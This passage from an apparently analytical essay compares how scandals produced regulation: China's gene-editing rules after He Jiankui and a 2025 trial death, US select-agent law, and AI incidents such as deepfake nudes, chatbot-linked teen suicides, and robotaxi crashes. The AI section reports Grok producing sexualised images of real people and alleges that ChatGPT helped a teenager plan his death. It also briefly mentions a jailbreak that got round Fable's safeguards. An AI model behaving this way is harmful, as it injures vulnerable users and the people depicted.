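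Nobody organised against the new laws either. Vaccine makers had an interest in lighter penalties, but no group of legislators could use a minority of votes to block the bill, as American senators did after Sandy Hook. Almost nobody lost money from the ban on implanting edited embryos, since no hospital profited from the practice. Bills already before the legislature also helped, because drafters could add a sentence to the Civil Code or an article to a criminal amendment instead of starting a new law.

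None of this helped the general regulation much. The premier signed it six years and ten months after He Jiankui's announcement, and it took effect seven months later. Xu and Liu call the process unusually fast, but they count only the 28 days between the State Council's approval and the official release, at the end of a process that had gone on for years.

Officials have not published their internal debates, so the reasons for the delay are partly guesswork. One is that hospitals and biotech companies stood to lose a lot of income if every early study needed approval. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that some institutions had been making money from experimental treatments. Another is that the State Council wanted safe trials but also wanted Chinese companies to develop new treatments quickly. The decision to drop prior approval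 suggests that speed mattered more to the government by 2025 than it had in 2019.

Another reason is that two regulators could claim authority over the same treatments. A therapy made from a patient's own cells can be regulated as a medical technique by the health commission or as a drug by the drug regulator. The lawyers Gu, Zheng and colleagues point out that the rules on techniques fell behind while the drug rules developed. The line between the two was still unsettled in April 2026, two weeks before Order 818 took effect, when the commission published a draft on approvals. In its explanation of the draft, the commission excluded therapies that a company could clearly make as standardised products on a large scale, and left some definitions for later.

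The wish for stronger penalties probably slowed the rule as well. The commission could have issued a rule of its own within months, but fines in the millions required the State Council, where other ministries had a say. Covid-19 then took up the health officials' time. By the end of 2020, the new offence in the Criminal Law had also closed the most embarrassing gap, which made the rule less urgent.

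### The critics and the official reply

Chinese bioethicists have mostly supported the new rules and criticised how the government applies them. Within days of He Jiankui's sentencing, Lei and a colleague, Renzong Qiu, objected that the court had published no explanation. In *Chinese Bioethicists: He Jiankui’s Crime is More than Illegal Medical Practice* (2020), they argue that the public had a right to more than the ambiguous summary from Xinhua, the state news agency. Three years later, according to Zhang and Lei, most scientists and bioethicists in China still did not know the details of the sentence or what limits the authorities had put on He's research on people.

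He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and began to advertise a gene therapy project for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Because of the secrecy, few academics challenged him in public, as they thought the subject was politically sensitive. In February 2023 Zhang and Lei invited him to an open meeting with about 110 participants, at least 70 of them Chinese academics, and he refused to answer questions from the audience. Chinese newspapers then questioned his plans, and this open discussion led him to stop marketing them online to patients without any new rule.

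Zhang and Lei also criticised the content of the 2023 measures, which do not directly address privately funded research, although He Jiankui had raised private money. Researchers must enter their studies in a national database, but nobody has to review the entries, which is the weakness the scandal had exposed. Order 818 fixes part of this. It applies to any hospital study of a new technique, whoever funds it, and provides for experts to evaluate what hospitals file. Zhu and Moreno write that many ethics committees are mere formalities and that few Chinese universities teach bioethics, which is harder to solve with rules.

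The official position is that He Jiankui broke existing rules and that China has since closed the gaps. Some bioethicists agree that he broke the rules. According to BioEdge's *Chinese bioethicists defend their country's reputation*, Xiaomei Zhai and three colleagues rejected the idea of China as a lawless "Wild East" and stressed that he had ignored national regulations. That is true, but it does not answer critics' complaint that the regulations carried a fine of $4,300. The health commission itself admitted in its note on the 2019 draft that the penalties were too weak. The state-run Global Times was more confident, citing experts who called the 2023 measures a "landmark document".

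The government also created a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee after the gene-edited baby scandal to coordinate policy across ministries. According to Joy Zhang's article *China's ethics guidelines*, published by the Progress Educational Trust, the committee lost its administrative function in 2023 and became a panel of academic experts. Its first major publication after that was a set of genome editing guidelines in 2024, which restated the ban on editing for reproduction. Zhang counts this as at least the fourth national version of the ban. She reads the guidelines as a sign that Beijing means to support more research on human genome editing.

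Order 818 requires the health commission to publish basic information about every study on file and offers rewards to people who report violations. These are the most concrete measures so far to address the complaint about secrecy. A hospital's own committees still decide whether to start a study. Xu, a member of China's national political advisory body, welcomes the regulation, but he and his co-author list the independence of ethics committees among the remaining problems.

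## When new rules miss the weakness

China made it a crime in 2020 to implant a gene-edited embryo, and He Jiankui remains the only scientist known to have done it. The offence covers only that act and does not address the ethics committees, managers and databases that failed to stop him. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died in Shanghai after doctors at a leading hospital gave her an experimental gene-editing treatment. The hospital's own ethics committee had approved the study, and nobody had edited an embryo or forged an approval. The public did not learn of the death for almost sixteen months.

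### How a rule comes to miss

Reforms sometimes miss the weakness because politicians use a scandal for other ends, as when Senator Kefauver used thalidomide to save part of a bill about drug prices. But they can also miss it when everyone sincerely wants to prevent a repeat, because the feature that puts a scandal in the news is often not the weakness that allowed it. He Jiankui became notorious for producing gene-edited twins, which he was able to do because no authority checked his ethics approval or reviewed his entry in the national study database.

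Lawmakers tend to write rules against a scandal's notorious feature, partly because it is easier to define. A court can decide whether somebody implanted an edited embryo much more easily than whether an ethics committee thought carefully enough. Where the law already requires committees to review studies, repeating the requirement changes little. Improving review takes trained members, inspectors and money every year, and the people who know most about a weakness often work for the institution that has it. The ban on edited embryos also had no real opponents, while stricter control of experimental treatments had many.

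China had faced the problem before. The Beijing journalist Jane Qiu (2026) writes in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that patients were already travelling there for unproven stem-cell treatments in 2006, and that a decade later bogus advertisements for immune therapies were all over the Chinese internet. Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with a rare cancer, found a Beijing hospital through a paid result on the search engine Baidu. His family spent more than 200,000 yuan there on an immune-cell treatment that did not work, and he died in April 2016.

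Much of the anger fell on Baidu, and within a month regulators ordered it to limit the advertisements on its results pages. But the hospital had sold the treatment, in partnership with an outside company. The health ministry responded to this by telling hospitals to stop selling such therapies and offer them only as clinical research, which hospitals could approve themselves. The number of these investigator-initiated trials grew elevenfold between 2015 and 2023, to more than a thousand, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). The ministry's order was hardly the main reason, since China was also trying to build a biotechnology industry, but the order left the research route open just as it was becoming popular.

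### A trial with one patient

The girl, whom reporters call Mei, had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder that can delay speech and learning. Live Science's *6-year-old in China dies after experimental treatment, investigation finds* reports that people with the syndrome usually have a normal lifespan and that Mei's case was mild. In July 2023 her parents approached Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine who was working on a gene therapy for a related condition.

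He proposed a base editor, a form of CRISPR that changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. The editor was too large to fit in one virus (Palmgren, 2026, *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*). The team therefore split the editor's instructions between two viruses, and both had to reach the same brain cell. Doctors would inject trillions of the viruses into Mei's spinal fluid.

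A couple raised about $860,000 from their savings and relatives for their daughter's gene-editing therapy, according to Borrell (2026), *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*. Chinese rules forbid hospitals to charge for an unproven therapy. Live Science reports that Zilong Qiu told the couple they were paying his company, which then paid for the procedure.

The Shanghai government's task force, which published its findings on November 13, 2026, traced 5.34 million yuan in donations. A company in Guangzhou received 3.46 million to make the viruses, one in Sichuan received 1.38 million to test them on large animals, and an education foundation received the rest. The family also gave cash and presents worth about 1.06 million yuan to four researchers on the team that developed the treatment. Most of that went to the first author of the team's later paper, a hospital researcher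 whom the task force identified only as Yang. Zilong Qiu accepted expensive liquor and electronics. The task force did not name the doctor in charge of the trial or anyone on the ethics committee as a recipient.

The hospital's ethics committee noticed that the safety evidence was thin and asked for more, but approved the trial on January 2, 2025, without receiving it. The final report on the monkeys came in February. All four had moderate to severe liver damage, and one given a high dose also had an injured kidney. Outside experts later judged that these results called for more safety studies before anyone treated a person. The task force found that Zilong Qiu's team did not promptly pass the report to the doctor running the trial. The parents remember hearing about the animal results but say the scientists seemed unconcerned.

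They signed the consent form on February 20. It listed serious complications, but the task force found that it gave no prominence to the risk of death. In a conversation the family recorded, Zilong Qiu promised that there would be "no safety catastrophes", according to McCarthy's *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*. Doctors injected the viruses on March 24. Mei developed a fever, her kidneys began to fail, and she died on March 31. Two days later the ethics committee ended the study, attributing her death to thrombotic microangiopathy (clotting in the small blood vessels) caused by the gene therapy.

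Gelsinger, too, had a mild form of his disease, and monkeys had fallen ill before he was treated. But reporters learned of his death within twelve days.

### From the death to the penalties

Some officials knew about Mei's death long before the public did. In September 2025 a district health department in Shanghai fined the hospital about $3,600 for poor oversight and for failing to register the trial as commercially sponsored. That was less than the $4,300 maximum fine that had embarrassed the government after He Jiankui's announcement. The hospital gave the doctor in charge, Yongguo Yu, verbal counselling.

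In February 2026 *Nature* published the team's paper on its experiments in mice and monkeys. The paper did not mention Mei's death, her parents' money or the monkey safety report. An earlier version the team had posted online thanked patients' families for their support, but the published one did not. Chinese media praised the work, and other parents in an online group that Mei's family belonged to became interested. Mei's parents asked the university for a retraction and an investigation, but it took no action. When they wrote to *Nature*, the journal replied that the ethical questions were for the university. Its deputy editor later told Retraction Watch (2026), which reports on scientific misconduct, that nobody had told the journal about a trial in people.

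The parents then told their story to reporters. *Science* and Retraction Watch published a joint investigation on July 23, 2026. Within a week, the university opened an inquiry and *Nature* attached a warning to the paper.

Two more deaths came to light within weeks. On August 5 the Shanghai company HuidaGene confirmed that a child with Duchenne muscular dystrophy had died in August 2025 after a high dose of its gene-editing therapy. The confirmation followed a months-long investigation by the health news site STAT, according to The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026). In March 2026, a man in his fifties with an autoimmune disease died in a trial backed by another company, RiboX, after receiving a treatment meant to reprogramme immune cells inside the body.

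HuidaGene said that the trial site had reported the death on time through the hospital's ethics process. RiboX said that it had told the American FDA, according to PharmaVoice. Both statements may be true. Chinese rules at the time required researchers to report deaths to ethics committees and regulators, but not to the public (Caixin Global, 2026). On this point the rule itself was weak, because researchers could follow it and still keep a death from the public.

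The Shanghai task force finished its work in less than four months. It found no faked data in the *Nature* paper, though some methods did not match the description. It dismissed Zilong Qiu and Yang and barred them from government science projects for five years. Yu lost his post as head of the hospital's research department and dropped two grades, and the head of the ethics committee's office also lost their post. The committee's chairman, a vice-president of the hospital, received a serious warning from the Communist Party. The task force announced no criminal charges.

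People who condemn the trial disagree about what kind of failure it was. The bioethicist Renzong Qiu, in *The M Case*, calls Zilong Qiu "a second He Jiankui", a rogue scientist without integrity. Joy Zhang, the sociologist who studied the aftermath of the earlier scandal, told McCarthy that this case worries her much more, because established scientists at one of China's most prestigious universities were responsible. The task force's findings support Zhang's view. The laboratory withheld a warning, the hospital's scientific review was inadequate, and the ethics committee waived its own request. Renzong Qiu accepts much of this too, describing the committee as a rubber stamp. He wants the National Health Commission to review every trial of this kind, and would bar scientists and doctors whose work concerns health from owning companies in the field.

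### Did the reforms after He Jiankui miss it?

The weakness was visible within weeks of He Jiankui's announcement, when the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2018 on Chinese hospitals that had treated cancer patients with CRISPR and then lost track of some of them. According to BioSpace's *Are China’s CRISPR Clinical Trials Running off the Rails?*, at least 19 of the 21 patients treated that year in one trial had died. Wu Shixiu, of the Hangzhou Cancer Hospital, said that CRISPR had caused none of the deaths but gave no details. Many of these patients would have died of their cancer anyway, so the figure is not evidence that the treatment was dangerous, but outsiders had no means of checking. The science ministry had only just asked another trial for its first report.

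Several rules that followed the edited babies were in force by the time Mei received her injection.

| Rule | In force in March 2025? | Effect on the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Article 1009 (2020) | Yes | Applied, but sets no penalty |
| Biosecurity Law (2020) | Yes | Required ethics review and a suitable hospital, and the trial had both on paper |
| Criminal offence of implanting edited embryos (2020) | Yes | None |
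| Ethics-review measures (2023) | Yes | Applied, but the committee approved the trial without the data it had requested |
| Health ministry's draft rules (February 2019) | Never adopted | Would have required the National Health Commission's approval |
| Order 818, the regulation on new biomedical technologies | No, from May 2026 | Would have required the hospital to file the study and report severe reactions |

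The claim that the reforms missed the weakness is therefore only partly right. The laws of 2020 did not address it, and the criminal offence did not address it at all. But health officials had recognised it by February 2019, when they proposed that no hospital should test gene editing on a patient without national approval. If the government had adopted that draft, officials outside Shanghai would have had to examine the trial before it began. The main fault of the 2023 measures was that people ignored them. Renzong Qiu writes that the university and the hospital had essentially not implemented the relevant regulations.

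Order 818 might have saved Mei, since it requires animal studies to show safety first. The hospital would have had to file the study by about January 9, giving the National Health Commission's experts roughly ten weeks to notice that the monkey report was missing. Calvin Ho, a legal scholar at Monash University, told McCarthy it would be speculation to say the new rules would have made a difference, though he hoped the institution might have taken more care.

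There are also reasons to doubt that the order fixes the weakness. It limits such trials to top-grade hospitals, but Mei died at one, Xinhua Hospital. A hospital's own committee still makes the decision, and the commission's experts have no deadline. The order bans charging patients, but the old rules did too, and the ban does little to stop parents from donating.

The order has been a strong deterrent so far. In August, Caixin Global reported that most advanced trials of this type had stopped and that none of the 93 studies registered under the new rules involved gene editing. People in the industry complained that the requirements were too strict. It is too early to tell whether hospitals are being careful or merely waiting.

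### Harm that nobody hears about

Order 818 took effect 83 days before the public learned of Mei's death, so the regulation cannot have been a response to public anger about it. The premier signed the order in September 2025, the same month a Shanghai district quietly fined the hospital. By then the State Council had dropped the plan for national approval and left the first decision to hospitals. Mei's death, in a trial that a hospital had approved for itself, would have been the best argument against that choice, but almost nobody who might have made the argument knew of the death. Wider knowledge of it might not have changed the outcome, since the government also wanted fast trials.

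The silence may have mattered to other patients. The child in HuidaGene's trial died less than five months after Mei, also after a large dose of adeno-associated virus. Doctors already knew that high doses of these viruses had killed patients elsewhere, so news from Shanghai would have added only a little to the warning. *Three deaths in China shake trust* (Cross, 2026) reports that Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew of both trials early on and expected them to end badly. His concern was private, so it put no pressure on regulators.

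Late disclosure also made the scandal easier for officials to answer, because they could point to a rule that already existed. The Chinese Society of Gene & Cell Therapy presented Order 818 as an effort to strengthen oversight, and the Shanghai task force told regulators to carry it out and promised inspections. Neither proposed bringing back national approval.

American politicians used the deaths in an existing argument about China. On August 20 two members of Congress, John Moolenaar and Ben Cline, urged the FDA to reject Chinese trial data unless it had inspected the site within the previous twelve months. The FDA carried out only 46 such inspections in China between 2012 and March 2023. The House of Representatives had already passed a measure against Chinese data in June, before anyone had reported the deaths. Inspections might push companies that want American approval to keep better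 records, but they would not protect a child in a one-patient trial that was never going to lead to an FDA application. Until the summer, American officials had envied the speed of the Chinese system, and in its latest budget report the FDA proposed a faster route to trials modelled partly on it.

### The anthrax letters and a list of germs

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. Congress already had a rule to build on. In 1995 an Ohio man with white supremacist ties had ordered plague bacteria by post, and a law passed the following year made laboratories register if they shipped or received certain dangerous organisms, known as select agents. The rule closely followed the Ohio case in covering transfers, and laboratories that merely kept the organisms did not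 have to register.

The Patriot Act of October 2001 barred several groups from possessing select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, and citizens of countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. A second law followed in June 2002, just over eight months after officials announced the first anthrax case. It required every laboratory that held a listed germ or toxin to register with the government, secure its stocks, accept inspections and report losses. The FBI checked everyone with access against criminal, immigration and other records.

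In February 2010 the FBI and the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades and had a legitimate reason to handle the spores. He had killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A 2011 National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of his colleagues never believed he was guilty.

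If the FBI was right, the new checks were aimed at the wrong people. Ivins was an American citizen with no criminal record, and he kept his access to anthrax for more than four years after the checks began. A panel of psychiatrists later found that the Army had overlooked a history of mental illness that should have disqualified him from his security clearance. Congress could not have known about Ivins in 2002, but the FBI had suggested publicly in November 2001 that the sender might well work in a laboratory.

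The register was better targeted than the background checks. In 2001 the government had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax, which slowed the investigation, but it had one after 2002.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002 to measure how the rules affected research. More researchers were publishing more papers after 2002, because the government had greatly increased its funding, but each paper cost two to five times as much. Authors also entered and left the field faster than in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the select agent list, which the team used for comparison. The rules probably caused only part of the extra cost. Some of the new money paid for secure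 buildings and vaccine development, which yield few papers, and a sudden rise in funding often brings smaller returns.

### When a narrow rule grows

The best defence of narrow rules is that they can create institutions that later do more. The select agent programme is an example. In July 2010, five months after the FBI closed the anthrax case, President Obama ordered a review of the programme. In 2012 new regulations required laboratories to assess the character and reliability of anyone who would handle the most dangerous agents, and to keep monitoring them. These rules addressed the threat from insiders eleven years after the letters. In 2015 an Army laboratory in Utah was found to have been shipping live anthrax that it believed was dead, and by 2017 the programme had rules on how to prove that a sample was harmless. Nobody had been thinking of either problem in 2002. The FDA's power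 over new drugs grew in a similar way, covering only safety in 1938 and adding effectiveness in 1962.

These programmes had staff and inspectors with a legal right to information, who kept learning about failures the original lawmakers had not foreseen. China's criminal ban on implanting edited embryos provides none of these. Police and prosecutors will use it if somebody repeats He Jiankui's experiment, but it gives nobody the job of watching hospitals. The national ethics committee might have done that, but it lost its administrative function in 2023.

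Order 818 is the first of China's reforms since 2018 that could plausibly grow in this way, because it gives the National Health Commission a regular supply of study plans and injury reports. Whether it does depends on what hospitals report. William Haseltine's *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates* treats the order's effect on disclosure as an open question. The order requires the commission to publish basic information about each study, but that is not the same as announcing a patient's death. The founder of a Chinese rare-disease organisation, who asked not to be named for fear of political repercussions, told Jane Qiu that she knew of other trials with unreported deaths.

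## AI incidents that have already changed rules

AI incidents have already led to new rules in the United States, China and Europe. Most of these rules are narrow, as was China's ban on implanting edited embryos. Regulators who could already suspend a permit or instruct an industry acted within days or weeks, while legislatures took from seven months to more than a year and a half.

### Sexualised deepfakes

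On October 2, 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned that someone had used AI to turn ordinary photos of her and two friends into nudes. Within a day, fake nudes of nine girls were circulating in her high school, sent by a fellow student from Snapchat accounts. According to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025), the school identified the student within a week, but the accounts stayed up for months. Snapchat took them down only after Senator Ted Cruz met the family and told his staff to contact the company.

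Berry's mother began writing to politicians in December 2023, and Cruz's office replied the following April. Time (2025) traces the law that followed to Berry and to Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey whose classmates had done the same thing in October 2023. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, nineteen months after the pictures appeared.

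The Act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Online platforms must also remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress gave them a year to prepare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that won control of drug advertising in 1938, began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026, after writing to fifteen companies the week before to remind them of it (FTC, 2026). Platforms face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, but CyberScoop reports that experts have doubts about the agency's resources and priorities.

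The bill met little organised opposition, and Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap all endorsed it. The two representatives who voted against it feared censorship, and some advocacy groups warned that the 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete legal material. The removal duty directly addresses what Berry's family went through with Snapchat, but the law does not regulate the software that made the pictures. Another student could make the same images today, though the risk of prosecution would be greater and the images would be removed sooner.

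The next scandal was about the software itself. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, thousands of which seemed to show minors. The American 48-hour rule would not take effect for more than four months.

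European regulators responded quickly. The British online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. Two days later X announced that the Grok account could no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, according to the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces much of EU law, opened its own inquiry on January 26. In June 2025 the British Parliament had made it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until early February 2026, about five weeks after the images spread.

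The European Union needed a new law, and it already had a suitable bill. In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mainly to give companies more time to comply. In March 2026 the European Parliament added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links to the outrage over Grok. Parliament and the member states reached a deal on May 7. The law came into force on July 27, almost seven months after the images spread, and the ban began to apply on December 2.

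China's legislators similarly used an open bill when they added a clause on gene editing to the Civil Code. The European bill, however, was otherwise meant to loosen the AI Act. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, from August 2026 to December 2027. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) quotes the Civil Liberties Union for Europe's objection that the package weakened protection of fundamental rights. So the Grok scandal produced one strict new ban in a law that delayed many other protections. The ban may have made the delay easier to vote for, although 174 members abstained in June.

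The ban covers more than apps sold for undressing people. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text, which prohibits supplying an AI system in two situations. In the first, the system's purpose is to make sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. In the second, such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company has not built in adequate safeguards. The second situation could apply to a general chatbot like Grok. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms. Some advocates for victims object to the requirement that the person be identifiable.

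This approach covers the tools that the Take It Down Act left alone. But NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban began. The only one that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. By the time of Parliament's vote in June, only eight of the 27 member states had named the authorities that would enforce the ban. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a separate law to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Three days is too short a time to judge enforcement, but the ban may stay in law and change little if national authorities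 are not ready to enforce it.

### Deaths after long chatbot conversations

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users converse with invented characters. The case became public in October 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship and that the company had not protected children. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility.

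The problem went far beyond two deaths: in October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the two boys' names and photographs were public, and their parents testified. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a conference panel at which Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at Oxford, attributed the political effect to society's "very low tolerance for harm to children". Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said on the same panel that it is hard to prove what caused such harm, and that governments had needed whistleblowers and companies' internal studies before they had enough evidence to act on social media. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no court ruled on what caused the harm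 in those cases, just as no court did after Jesse Gelsinger's death.

New York was the first state to act. Its budget law of May 2025 included a rule that operators of AI companions must look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243 went further. Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, Garcia campaigned for it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, just under a year after her lawsuit. The law covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must do several things:

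- tell users that they are talking to a machine, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and cut off users' access to the chatbot if they don't have one;
- remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexual images away from them;
- report every year, from July 2027, to the state's suicide prevention office.

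People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator's budget.

The first duty would probably not have saved Setzer. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that he knew the character was not a real person, and the app already displayed a message that everything its characters said was made up. The suicide procedure is much closer to what went wrong in both cases, though its value depends on how well a company detects danger in a conversation that may run to thousands of messages. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. He argued that the bill was so broad that it might amount to a total ban on children using these products. AB 1064 dealt with the chatbot's design, which both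 families blamed, while SB 243 mostly deals with warnings and emergencies.

Congress has been slower. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to hand over information about how their chatbots affect children, and Raine's father and Garcia told a Senate subcommittee about their sons. The next month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Congress had passed no companion chatbot law when California's took effect on January 1, 2026. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what he regarded as excessive state regulation of AI, but he exempted state child safety laws from the federal override he wanted Congress to pass. Washington State passed its own companion chatbot law in 2026.

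The companies acted sooner than most legislators. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These changes addressed product design more directly than SB 243 does, but they were voluntary, so the companies can reverse them at any time.

### Driverless cars

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

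The suspension came 22 days after the crash, which was only part of the reason for it. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting what had happened, saying the company had at first shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. An outside law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had relied on the video to inform officials and had not mentioned the dragging, although connection problems had interrupted the video at the meetings. Cruise eventually admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. The company held the records, as in gene therapy trials, but in this case officials obtained them within weeks.

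The suspension was an order against one company, not a general rule like the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. A general rule came in September 2024, when California passed a law that lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer if a driverless car breaks traffic laws. Police previously had nobody to ticket in such cases. The law took effect in July 2026.

The same department acted against Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, in November 2026. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had seemingly tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280. The order against freeway driving took effect on November 11, within days of the incidents, although *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an announcement six days later. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: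 California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (KQED, 2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on May 18, but they had not worked. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo says that the incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in every market, although California's order does not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin. An order from one state with licensing power can therefore change what a company does nationally.

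The company also says its cars are safer than human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, with comparable human driving and found 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone. If that is right, a rider who takes an ordinary taxi because Waymo has left the freeway may be in more danger, and that harm would go almost unnoticed, like the harm to patients waiting for a slow drug approval. But the analysis is Waymo's own, and most of those miles were on city streets, because the company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. A good average is also weak evidence about the risk to road workers of a car driving into their closure at speed. The DMV's order was a reasonable match for the fault, because it was limited to freeways and left the company's city service running.

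Neither order reduces the crashes that human drivers cause, which are far more common. The Cruise car in San Francisco became national news, while the human driver who first hit the woman got almost no attention.

### A capability shown without a disaster

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of weaknesses in the software that critical systems and the internet depend on. The announcement, rather than an attack, alarmed national security officials and financial regulators, who worried that models like it would make attacks on banks and other networks much easier.

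This was a sharp change for the Trump administration, which had rescinded a 2023 order by President Biden that required developers of frontier models to share safety test results with the government. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes how this hands-off approach shifted after Mythos.

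In early June, about two months after the model's debut, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to strengthen their networks against AI-powered attacks and to build a classified process for testing the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models. Trump also invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. AI companies can therefore decline to give early access, whereas Congress in 1938 required drug companies to wait 60 days so that officials could object.

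Officials acted much more forcefully later that week, putting export controls on both Mythos and Fable, its public version, after Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help build a common scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions). At about the same time, OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model later involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI released it widely on July 9, after talks about the model's safeguards.

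The administration denies that it runs an informal licensing system. Either way, the export controls were the only part of the response that bound a developer, and they lasted two weeks. The executive order remains but binds only federal agencies. By the measures used here, Mythos led to a quick response that targeted the danger it revealed but had little lasting force over the companies.

Mythos shows that policy can move before anyone is hurt. It had the unusual advantage that Anthropic could demonstrate the capability and intelligence agencies could understand it without public alarm. Anthropic also announced the danger itself, although it has an interest in appearing to have the most powerful model. Kahn and Forlini note that many people have dismissed such warnings as marketing. Software weaknesses are also a familiar problem with established agencies in charge, which may not be true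 of a model that deceives its developers.

### China's rules and what set them off

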